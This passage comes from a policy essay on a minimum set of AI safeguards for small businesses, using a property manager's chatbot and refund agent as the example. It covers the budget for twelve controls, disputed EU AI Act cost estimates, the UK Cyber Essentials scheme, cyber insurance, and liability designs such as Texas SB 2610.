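At 15:00 the owner has the vendor set up a fixed message that replaces the chatbot's answer whenever a tenant uses a word on a list. Telling the chatbot to be more careful about gas would still rely on the model to respond correctly. Some tenants with questions about a gas bill will see an emergency warning first, but this is a minor inconvenience. The employee also adds a warning about gas to the heating guide.

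At 16:00 she starts the full test again, with ten new descriptions of a leak. One of them, "it stinks of rotten eggs by the cooker", contains none of the listed words, and the chatbot suggests cleaning the drain. She leaves the chatbot off overnight.

On Thursday the vendor extends the list, and the employee writes ten new descriptions. The chatbot passes on all ten and on the original 60. The owner signs the record, switches the chatbot back on at 14:00 and writes to both tenants to explain what went wrong. For the next month, the employee reads every conversation that triggers the fixed message and every conversation that mentions a smell without triggering it.

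## What the minimum costs

The property manager would spend roughly $12,000 on the twelve controls in the first year and $8,000 in each later year if it runs all three of its systems. That is far below the €193,000–330,000 that some articles give as a small firm's cost of complying with the EU's AI Act. That range comes from a 2021 study of a company that, unlike the property manager, makes a high-risk product.

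### A budget for 12 people

Every number in this budget is an illustration, and an owner should replace it with her own. The main assumptions are:

- An hour of staff time costs $45. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put private employers' average cost, including benefits, at about that level in 2025.
- A business account for the staff assistant costs $25 per person a month, within the usual range for such plans in 2025.
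- A web designer or IT contractor charges $100 an hour.
- The chatbot's model changes three times a year, and each repeat of the 60-question test takes five hours.
- Somebody spends five minutes every working morning looking at the agent's refunds and bookings.

The budget leaves out the price of the chatbot and the agent themselves. It also leaves out the time employees spend with tenants who ask the chatbot to speak to a person, because most of those tenants would otherwise have phoned the office.

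| Use | Control | Set-up hours | Hours every year | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 1. List and named owner | 1 | 2 | |
| | 2. Forbidden uses | 1 | 3 | |
| | 3. Accounts, login, data terms | 4 | 3 | $3,600 a year |
| | 4. What data to enter, with a staff meeting | 14 | 6 | |
| | 12. Incident page | 2 | 1 | |
| Chatbot adds | 5. Disclosure and a person | 2 | 2 | $200 once |
| | 6. Approved documents and topics | 6 | 6 | |
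| | 7. Spending and request caps | 1 | 1 | |
| | 11. Test of 60 questions | 14 | 21 | $200 once |
| | 12. Logs and monthly reading | 2 | 14 | |
| Agent adds | 8. Least permissions | 3 | 2 | |
| | 9. Two-stage design | 4 | 1 | $1,000 once |
| | 10. Approval limit and daily refund cap | 1 | 9 | |
| | 11. Test of 20 emails | 4 | 6 | |
| | 12. Morning check | 1 | 21 | |

The first year includes the set-up and a full year of upkeep.

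| Use | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 37 hours, $5,265 | 15 hours, $4,275 |
| Chatbot adds | 69 hours, $3,505 | 44 hours, $1,980 |
| Agent adds | 52 hours, $3,340 | 39 hours, $1,755 |
| All three | 158 hours, $12,110 | 98 hours, $8,010 |

Accounts, testing and log reading (controls 3, 11 and 12) make up about two-thirds of the first year's cost. The largest item is the $3,600 for subscriptions, which may not count as a safety cost. If the firm would have bought business accounts anyway, the controls cost $8,510 in the first year and $4,410 after that.

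The controls that limit losses most directly are among the cheapest. Setting the approval limit and the daily refund cap takes an hour, which costs $45, and the chatbot's spending caps cost $90 in the first year. The firm can't check whether the chatbot's answers are right by changing a setting, so staff do this themselves, and it takes about a third of the first year's staff time.

### Three, 12 and 100 employees

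Only the subscriptions and the staff meetings grow directly with headcount. In the first year they come to $367.50 per person, and everything else costs $7,700 whether the firm has three employees or 100. For a firm with *n* employees, the first year therefore costs

$7,700 + $367.50 × *n*

| Employees | First year, total | First year, per employee | Later years, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8,800 | $2,930 | $1,700 |
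| 12 | $12,110 | $1,010 | $670 |
| 100 | $44,450 | $440 | $360 |

A three-person firm pays nearly seven times as much per employee as a firm of 100. The real gap is probably smaller, because a firm of 100 will have more documents to maintain, more refunds to approve and more people asking for exceptions. A tiny firm can also save a lot by running fewer systems. If a three-person firm ran only a staff assistant, it would spend about $1,960 in the first year, or $650 per employee.

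### What certificates cost

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate is cheap by comparison. In 2025 the self-assessed version cost £320 for organizations with fewer than ten employees, £440 for those with 10 to 49 and £500 for those with 50 to 249, all before VAT. The fee doesn't cover the time it takes to fix an organization's computers, and the assessment doesn't check whether a chatbot's answers are right.

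Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has no comparable list price because certifiers quote by the number of audit days. At €1,550 a day, the rate for quality audits in the 2021 study, a five-day audit would cost €7,750, excluding any payment for preparation. AIUC-1 costs at least five figures, according to its founders, so even the cheapest AIUC-1 certificate would cost more than the property manager spends on all its controls in a later year.

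The cost of complying with the GDPR is a better comparison, since that law also applies to ordinary firms that buy their software. The 2021 study collected several estimates. One was €330–495 per employee, or about €4,000–5,900 for a firm of 12. Another, from 2013, put the average small or medium-sized firm's extra cost at €3,000–7,200 a year. The first year of the twelve controls costs more than either estimate, at roughly €10,000, which most firms of this size can afford but is not trivial.

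### Where the €193,000–330,000 comes from

The European Commission commissioned *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) to estimate what its planned AI law would cost. This part of the study is based on two interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert, who worked on health software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device on the EU market. At a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered his figures the most realistic.

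Most of the money goes on a *quality management system*, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product.

| One-off cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Training 100 employees for half an hour each | €1,600 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
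| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 |
| Documents on the quality system | €3,200 |
| Documents on the product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

The yearly €71,400 consists of €9,000 for an audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee who maintains the system, at €32 an hour. A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750–174,800 at the start. The study's table swaps the column headings for companies with and without a quality system, so anyone who reads only the table would conclude that having one makes compliance more expensive.

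Renda and colleagues also adjusted the estimate for smaller companies. They treated about half of most set-up costs as fixed and the rest as proportional to staff, and kept the yearly costs fixed. By their formula, a company of 12 without a quality system would pay about €179,000–256,000 in the first year, including the yearly costs. That is €14,900–21,300 per employee, compared with €2,600–4,000 in a company of 100. The smaller company would also have to hire one more person solely to look after the quality system.

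None of this applies to the property manager, because the AI Act requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk systems, and neither a chatbot for repairs nor an assistant that drafts letters is high-risk. The study also distinguishes small firms that develop AI from those that buy a standard certified product, which pay for compliance only through the product's price. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), uses outside the high-risk category would cost businesses nothing. That was too optimistic, since disclosure notices and staff training take some time, but it is much closer to the property manager's costs than €193,000.

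The estimate is also out of date for many companies that do make high-risk products. Under the final Act, most providers of Annex III systems, including hiring tools, can assess their own compliance. Without the outside audits and document review, the one-off total falls to €124,900–224,900. The 2026 amendment also lets small providers simplify their quality systems, which should lower the total further.

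### The dispute over the estimate

Industry groups have used the study to argue that the Act would ruin small firms. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) that a small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law.

CEPS, the research centre that led the study, disputed Mueller's figures. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that Mueller simply added €330,000 and €71,400, and notes that only providers without a quality system would face the full set-up cost. CEPS also rejected the €31 billion estimate because Mueller had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the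 work.

The Commission's official assessment had the opposite problem, because it left out quality systems. Its staff said that most companies making AI systems already had them, so including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That reasoning is hard to apply to small companies, which are less likely to have a quality system, according to the study. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticize the Commission for using the study as its main source but excluding some of its costs. They also note that Mueller's think tank seems to have missed the difference between the two documents.

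CEPS is right about who has to pay, and Mueller had good reason to include the cost of the quality system for a new company. The study's estimate may even be too low for such a company, because it leaves out legal fees and the cost of launching late.

A second estimate fell within the same range. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) estimated that a small or medium-sized firm would pay €301,200, or €229,444 with help from publicly funded support centres, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. When they calculated the cost in proportion to the value of the AI market, the result was about €4 million, so the choice of method can affect the estimate more than any detail of the law.

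More recent figures come from the German AI Association's *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organizations, most of them AI developers, with five to 4,000 employees. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000–300,000 a year. These are the companies' forecasts, made before the standards were finished, and Kilian runs a business that tests AI systems. Still, they make it plausible that a small provider of high-risk AI faces six-figure costs.

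Such figures tend to grow as people repeat them. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the initial cost for a 50-person maker of AI tools at €320,000–600,000 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). The lower figure is almost exactly the 2021 study's highest first-year estimate for 50 employees. The upper figure appears to be the sum of three figures that different companies gave in the German interviews (€300,000, €200,000 and €100,000). *The SME Compliance Paradox* (Amberg, 2025) applies the €193,000–330,000 range to "smaller organizations" without mentioning that the study modelled a medical device maker.

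An owner who believes these figures may give up a harmless chatbot, or decide that compliance is hopeless and ignore the rules that do apply to her. Kilian and colleagues expect companies without high-risk systems to follow the high-risk programmes voluntarily as a precaution, and warn that the cost could be excessive for them.

### Costs the budget leaves out

The owner's time is worth more than $45 an hour if she is also the firm's best salesperson. If she does 20 of the first year's 158 hours and could have earned the firm $150 an hour finding new flats to manage, the true cost is $2,100 higher.

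Giving up a use can cost the firm more than most of the controls. Under the rule against ranking rental applicants, an employee reads all 40 applications for a flat instead of ten. At five minutes each, the other 30 take two and a half hours. If the firm lets 20 flats a year, that is 50 hours, or $2,250. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a factory where animals kept triggering the safety barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned it after looking at the Act's requirements. She doesn't name the company or give the cost of the shutdowns, so readers can't check whether the company made the right choice.

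Delay also costs money. If the chatbot fails its test and launches a month late, employees answer the phone for another month. Writing for an association of small digital companies, Toffaletti (2025) says in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that developers must either guess what compliance requires and risk costly rework, or wait. ACT (2026), another trade group, points out that the new deadline of December 2027 doesn't make compliance any cheaper. The property manager faces less risk of rework or waiting, because most of its controls don't depend on unfinished standards.

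Answering customers' questionnaires about how the firm uses AI also costs money. A housing charity, a pension fund and three private landlords might each send one in a different format. At three hours each, the answers would cost $675 a year without making any tenant safer. The one-page list from control 1 shortens the work, but only a form that all five customers accept would remove most of it.

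### What the firm gets for the money

The data on losses are much weaker than the data on costs. Neither OWASP's incident records nor insurers' short loss histories show how often a small firm's chatbot or agent fails, so any claim that the controls save a specific amount each year is a guess.

It is easier to calculate how much loss the controls would have to prevent to justify their cost. If a wrong answer about notice costs a tenant $1,500, preventing nine such errors would save tenants more than the firm spends on all twelve controls in the first year. The refund limits are even easier to justify because they cost $45. In the earlier example of 200 fraudulent refunds, a $500 daily cap saves $9,500, so the expected savings exceed the cost in the first year if the chance of such an attack is above about 1 in 200.

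The full set of agent controls is harder to justify this way because it costs an average of $2,280 a year over three years. The earlier example for Hand's formula assumed an expected loss of $2,000 a year, so the controls would cost more than they saved even if they removed the whole risk. They also prevent smaller losses, such as a plumber sent to the wrong flat, but the morning check alone costs $945 a year. The owner could switch to checking twice a week for about $390 a year, if she accepts that a fraud might then run for several days at up to $1,220 a day.

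She also has the option of not using the agent, so she shouldn't conclude that it can run without controls. If it saves the office five hours a week, that is 260 hours a year, worth $11,700, which can easily cover the cost of supervising it. If it saves only half an hour a week, it saves 26 hours a year but needs 39 hours of upkeep, and the firm should switch it off.

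## Who should set the minimum and how it should be enforced

The twelve controls are voluntary. The owner of the property management company could spend $12,000 on them and lose a landlord to a cheaper rival that spent nothing. For the controls to work as a minimum, someone has to publish them, keep them up to date and give firms a reason to follow them. Britain has tried to do this for ordinary computer security since 2014 with its Cyber Essentials scheme, and has struggled most with giving firms a reason to join.

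### What Cyber Essentials has achieved

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* lists the scheme's five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm completes an online questionnaire, gets board-level sign-off and sends it to an assessor. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outsider also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. The outside test can reveal faults that self-assessment misses. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, judged that it already met about 90% of the basic requirements, but the Plus assessment turned up faults it hadn't noticed.

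Certified organizations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost, if the certificate covers the whole organization. Central government also requires a certificate for some contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT services.

The main evidence on the scheme comes from Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned. In late 2023 the researchers surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had, and interviewed 33 from the first group. Most of the results are opinions, because the researchers didn't try to count attacks, which can be rare and which victims often don't disclose. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats, and 85% said the scheme had improved their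 understanding of the risks. But the organizations without certificates rated their own understanding and confidence about as highly, which the researchers attributed to likely overconfidence.

The survey also has a sampling problem. Many certificate holders received it through the companies that had certified them, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those companies had passed the survey on. They also couldn't match the two groups in detail, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the scheme.

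### Does the certificate cut insurance claims by 92%?

The scheme's best-known statistic is that certified organizations make 92% fewer insurance claims. Clark used it in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as cyber security minister in October 2024, to argue that the government could now prove the scheme works, but she didn't explain which organizations were compared. An earlier version of the figure, 80% fewer claims in 2022, came from comparing certified organizations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92% may well come from the same method, though neither Clark nor the NCSC confirms it.

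Comparing customers with the same policy removes differences in cover, but it doesn't make the firms alike. A business that applies for a security certificate probably cares more about security to begin with. Suppose that careful firms make one claim per 100 firms a year, careless firms make 15, and the certificate changes nothing. If all certified firms are careful and 80% of the others are careless, the uncertified firms make

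0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.2 claims per 100

The certified firms make one, which is 92% fewer. These numbers are extreme, but they show that self-selection alone could produce the whole effect.

There is good evidence that the five controls work. In 2015 Such and colleagues examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019 they studied 20 small and medium-sized firms, where the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. It is less clear that the certificate makes firms adopt the controls. When Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Some of them surely overstated this. One large business admitted that, without the scheme, nobody would have been monitoring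 its 500 to 600 computers that were near the end of their life.

The wealth manager St James's Place is a more informative case because its firms didn't choose certification for themselves. It told its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and it reports around 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme for the government, so it has an interest in the result. There was also no comparison group, and other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. Clark went further, saying that organizations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But in the evaluation, only 8% of the organizations that used the scheme to manage supplier risk had noticed a fall, while 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell.

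### Why so few firms have one

In February 2024, just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible (The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*). Uptake depends heavily on size. Among private businesses, about 31% of large ones had a certificate in the year to early 2023, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 employees and 0.2% of the smallest.

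The number has grown since. In the year to June 2026, 46,245 certificates were awarded at the basic level, which every Plus holder also needs. *Cyber Essentials statistics*, by CyberSmart, a company that sells help with certification, puts that at 3.26% of businesses with employees and under 1% of all businesses. Nearly three-quarters of these certificates were renewals, so the scheme gained only about 12,000 new ones that year (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*).

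DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount in November on certification for organizations with fewer than 250 employees, which brings the fee down to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. More than 230 companies have signed a pledge to require the certificate in their supply chains, and they can refer groups of small suppliers for free certification. If uptake hardly rises in 2027, the fee was never the main obstacle. If more suppliers apply for free certification than the government can fund, it could choose among them at random and compare incidents at the suppliers chosen with incidents at the rest, which could settle the argument about self-selection.

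The British experience suggests that an AI baseline with a short list of requirements and a cheap certificate will mostly attract firms that were already careful. Other firms need a stronger reason to comply, so it matters who sets the minimum and what power they have.

### Five candidates

A good rule-setter knows what goes wrong, wants to prevent it, and has the authority to make firms act. It can also revise the rules quickly and is accountable to someone if the rules are bad. This table gives rough judgements of the five obvious candidates, none of which does well on every criterion.

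| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Authority | Speed of revision | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | Broad but shallow | Public pressure, often after a scandal | Every firm | Years | Voters and courts |
| Standards bodies | Deep on security | Members' interests | None of their own | Months to years | Mostly members |
| Insurers | Good once they have claims data | Fewer insured losses | Customers only | Each renewal | Regulators and shareholders |
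| Vendors | Best on the product | Sales | Customers only | Days | Mostly shareholders |
| Large customers and professional bodies | Best on the trade | Their own risk or reputation | Suppliers or members | Next contract or rule change | Themselves or members |

**Legislators and regulators** are the only candidates that can bind a firm with no insurance, no large customers and no interest in safety. But small firms may not notice a new law. In June 2025 KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs about the EU's AI Act. Half didn't know the law, 7% were well informed, and 2–3% were preparing for it. Three in ten already used tools such as ChatGPT, so at most one user in ten was preparing. Among firms with at least ten employees, 44% expected the Act to affect them, yet almost none had taken any measures.

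Some of this inaction was reasonable, since the chatbot rules were more than a year away and most small firms have few duties under the Act. But four in ten respondents didn't know whether the law would affect them, and a firm can't sensibly decide to do nothing until it knows that. A legislature could reduce the confusion by passing a short law that bases a firm's duty on how it uses the model, and leaving the list of controls to a body that can revise it every year.

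Standards bodies have the experts for that job, but they tend to write for organizations that can spare staff to attend their meetings. This helps explain why a firm of 12 people faces 72 provisions from ETSI and 191 requirements from OWASP. CIS avoided this problem with its Implementation Group 1. A government that refers to a standard in law can insist on a similar version for small organizations that is free to read and has first been tested by a few office managers.

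It makes more sense for vendors to build the required protections and for someone else to decide what they are. Vendors understand their products best and can change a setting for every customer overnight. But a refund cap can look like a defect in a sales demonstration, while the loss from a missing cap falls mostly on the customer. A vendor that wrote the minimum would also be tempted to include whatever its product already did.

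**Large customers** can get thousands of firms to meet a standard at once, as St James's Place did. But they usually protect only themselves, and each may send its own questionnaire. A shared certificate solves much of that problem. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, used to spend up to four hours on a single questionnaire and says its Cyber Essentials certificate now frees up that time. The property manager's tenants are harder to protect this way, because no tenant is big enough to demand anything.

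**Professional bodies** could fill some of that gap. An association of letting agents knows which wrong answers cost tenants money. It could write the ten questions on rent and deposits once for all its members and expel any who ignored them. But its members fund it, so it may hesitate to expel anyone, and a firm can often trade without joining. It would be better at writing test questions than at enforcing the whole minimum.

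### What cyber insurance has taught insurers

Insurers pay for losses, so they seem to have the best reason to prevent them. People have predicted since at least 2001 that cyber insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* checked such predictions in 2019 by interviewing nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and reviewing other research.

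Woods and Moore found little support for the claim that insurers improve their customers' security. A study of 44 application forms found only very basic questions about technology, and 45% of the pricing formulas in a sample of US filings did not account for security. Few contracts required customers to maintain their controls after buying the policy. Discounts were also far smaller than the cost of most controls, and Woods and Moore compare using them to improve security with using student cinema discounts to get more people into higher education.

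Competition among insurers was a large part of the problem. Brokers sent customers to the insurers with the easiest application forms. Brokers also earn a percentage of the premium, so they had reason to negotiate for broad cover with few conditions instead of a lower price. The payment card industry avoided this competition by agreeing on one security standard, which it can enforce by stopping a shop from accepting cards. Insurers have no comparable means of enforcement, and Woods and Moore think a joint standard among them would probably break competition law.

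Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, changed the cyber insurance market. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that it gave an opening to insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Insurers began to demand more of customers before selling them a policy, although some organizations could no longer get useful cover. Claims had also begun to show which controls matter. According to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Woods found that stolen login details and a lack of enforced multi-factor authentication were the root cause of roughly 40–60% of incidents. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, still calls cyber insurance an "under-realised" way to govern security.

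AI insurance closely resembles early cyber insurance. Some insurers compete by asking applicants for less, as Testudo does, and others exclude AI altogether, which protects the insurer but doesn't make any tenant safer. AIUC-1 requires much more, but only of vendors. Cyber insurers took about two decades and a wave of ransomware to start scrutinizing applicants closely. AI insurers can learn from that history, but legislators shouldn't count on them to set the minimum soon.

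Insurers can help in other ways. Woods and Moore found that their clearest success was help after an incident, which all nine underwriters believed reduced losses. The property manager, for example, could call someone on a Saturday night who knows how to freeze a misbehaving agent. Insurers could also record AI claims in a common format, including the type of system and the controls in place, which would eventually give owners and courts a real figure for P in Hand's formula.

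### Put each duty where it costs least

Whoever sets the minimum also has to decide who carries out each control. The law professor Guido Calabresi offered a principle for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it is worth taking.

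If bargaining took no time or money, a vendor and its customers would often reach the same result themselves. Suppose a vendor can build and maintain a refund cap for $50,000, or $10 for each of its 5,000 customers. If each customer instead paid a contractor $200 to add a cap, they would spend $1 million in total. All 5,000 would gladly pay the vendor $10 more, but no single office manager can negotiate a change to the product, and many won't think of a cap until they have lost money. A rule can lead to the agreement that the vendor and its customers would have made.

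The vendor can't do everything, though. A $50 cap suits the property manager, but with it a furniture shop would have to approve almost every refund by hand. The vendor also doesn't know whether the repairs policy in the chatbot's folder is still correct, while the office manager can check in five minutes. Most of the twelve controls are therefore divided between the vendor and the organization.

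| Control | Cheapest for the vendor | Cheapest for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4. List, forbidden uses, data rule | Show every permission on one page | Write the list and rules, and tell staff |
| 3. Accounts and data terms | Multi-factor authentication on; no training on customers' data | Close former employees' accounts |
| 5. Disclosure and a person | Notice on by default | Answer the messages |
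| 6. Documents and topics | Show the passage behind each answer | Keep documents current |
| 7, 10. Caps and approval | Low limits, switched on and enforced outside the model | Choose the amounts and read the requests |
| 8, 9. Permissions and design | Start with no access; separate reading from acting | Grant only what each task needs |
| 11. Testing | Test for attacks; announce model updates | Test the firm's own questions |
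| 12. Logs, off switch, incident plan | Build the logs and the switch | Read the logs and practise |

If the products came with disclosure, caps, approval limits and the two-stage design, the owner in the earlier budget would save at most $1,560 in the first year, about 13% of the total. Most of the rest pays for accounts and for work that only her staff can do. Firms that never set up any controls would benefit more, because their agents would still start with a cap.

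One objection is that vendors' precautions will make customers less careful. Some owners will stop reading the logs because they hear that their agent is "safe by default," and some will raise every limit on the first day because the warnings annoy them. But the software can record who changed a limit and when. The vendor should bear most of the loss if it shipped an agent with no cap, and the owner should bear it if she raised a $50 cap to $5,000. Vendors' contracts currently prevent much of this by limiting what a customer can recover to a year's fees. Applying Calabresi's principle therefore requires a law that those contracts can't override, at least for missing defaults.

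### Rules, labels, contracts and legal protection

A mandatory rule reaches the firms that need it most, but someone has to check that they comply. If 21% of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees use AI, as in DSIT's survey, there are about 294,000 firms to check. Visiting each one annually would take 1,470 inspectors making 200 visits a year. Fifteen inspectors could visit a random 1% and also follow up complaints. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British security think tank, told The Record that he didn't know whether making Cyber Essentials compulsory would justify the cost of enforcing it, although he also worried that the government had offered "carrots" without any "sticks". A mandate on vendors would cost much less to check, because there are far fewer of them and an inspector can buy the product and look at its settings.

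A voluntary label costs the government little and lets careful firms show customers that they are careful. That helps customers choose between firms even if the label changes nobody's behaviour. The weakness of a voluntary label is that few firms adopt it.

Making the label a condition of contracts works better for the firms it reaches. In the 2024 evaluation, 35% of certificate holders gave a requirement in government contracts as the main reason they first applied. That result is hard to reconcile with a government statement, reported by Muncaster, that nobody who sought a certificate in the past year did so because a customer had asked. A contract condition also does not affect firms that sell only to the public. A city that pays the property manager to run social housing could require the AI controls, but the tenants of a purely private landlord would not benefit.

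The fourth design gives compliant firms some protection in court. It needs no inspectors, because a firm has to prove its compliance only if someone sues.

### Texas SB 2610

Texas adopted this design for data breaches in 2025 through SB 2610, which added the Texas Legislature's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) to the state's business code. The law creates no security duties, though people often describe it as scaling them by headcount. If a business with fewer than 250 employees holds sensitive personal information and can show that it had a suitable security programme at the time of a breach, the victims can't recover *exemplary damages*, the extra sum a court awards to punish a defendant. The standard for a suitable programme depends on the size of the business.

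| Employees | What the programme must include |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified requirements, including password policies and appropriate staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate requirements, including CIS's Implementation Group 1 |
| 100 to 249 | A recognized framework, such as the full CIS Controls or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards |

The law is unclear about what the smallest firms need to do. A separate clause requires every programme, whatever the firm's size, to conform to a recognized framework. If that clause is read literally, a firm of 12 would need a full framework as well as its simplified requirements, and the tiers would be pointless. A court would probably avoid that reading, but this is not yet certain. A cautious owner could adopt CIS's Implementation Group 1, which the law sets for firms with 20 employees, but she would lose some of the relief the law was supposed to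 give.

Suppose the property manager were in Texas and its agent sent 300 tenants' bank details to a criminal. A court would order the firm to pay $30,000 in compensation and, if it had no suitable programme, another $60,000 in exemplary damages. The tenants would get full compensation either way, which is the best feature of the design. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) stresses that the law does not give general immunity, and notes that lawyers have begun to sue small and midsize businesses even over breaches that affected few people.

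NFIB, a small-business lobby, expects the law to encourage investment in security (*Small Business Owners Thank Texas Legislature for Sending Cybersecurity Bill*, 2025). The incentive is probably weak. Texas courts award exemplary damages mainly for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a firm that trains its staff and manages its passwords is unlikely to be grossly negligent, so protection from those damages is worth least to the firms that qualify for it. The law also covers only breaches, so it wouldn't matter to a tenant who got the wrong notice period or to an owner whose agent paid a stranger.

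The statute refers to the current versions of outside standards, so the legislature doesn't have to vote on every revision, and it gives firms at least a year to catch up after an update appears. Both provisions are worth copying, but the headcount tiers aren't, because a firm of 19 people whose agent handles thousands of payments would qualify with passwords and training.

An AI version could set its tiers by use instead, as the twelve controls already do. To make the protection worth having, the law could also waive fines for a compliant firm's first mistake if the firm corrects it promptly. The owner would show that she had complied with records she already keeps, such as the dated screenshot of the refund cap and the signed test results.

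This kind of protection still depends on owners hearing about the law, and half of the Dutch entrepreneurs had not heard of the AI Act. Vendors should therefore be required to include the few controls that prevent the largest losses as defaults in any agent they sell that can spend money. A public agency such as the NCSC could publish the minimum requirements for deployers as an optional AI section of Cyber Essentials and revise them every year. Government contracts could be the first to require this section, and the fee discount and free insurance could be extended to cover it.
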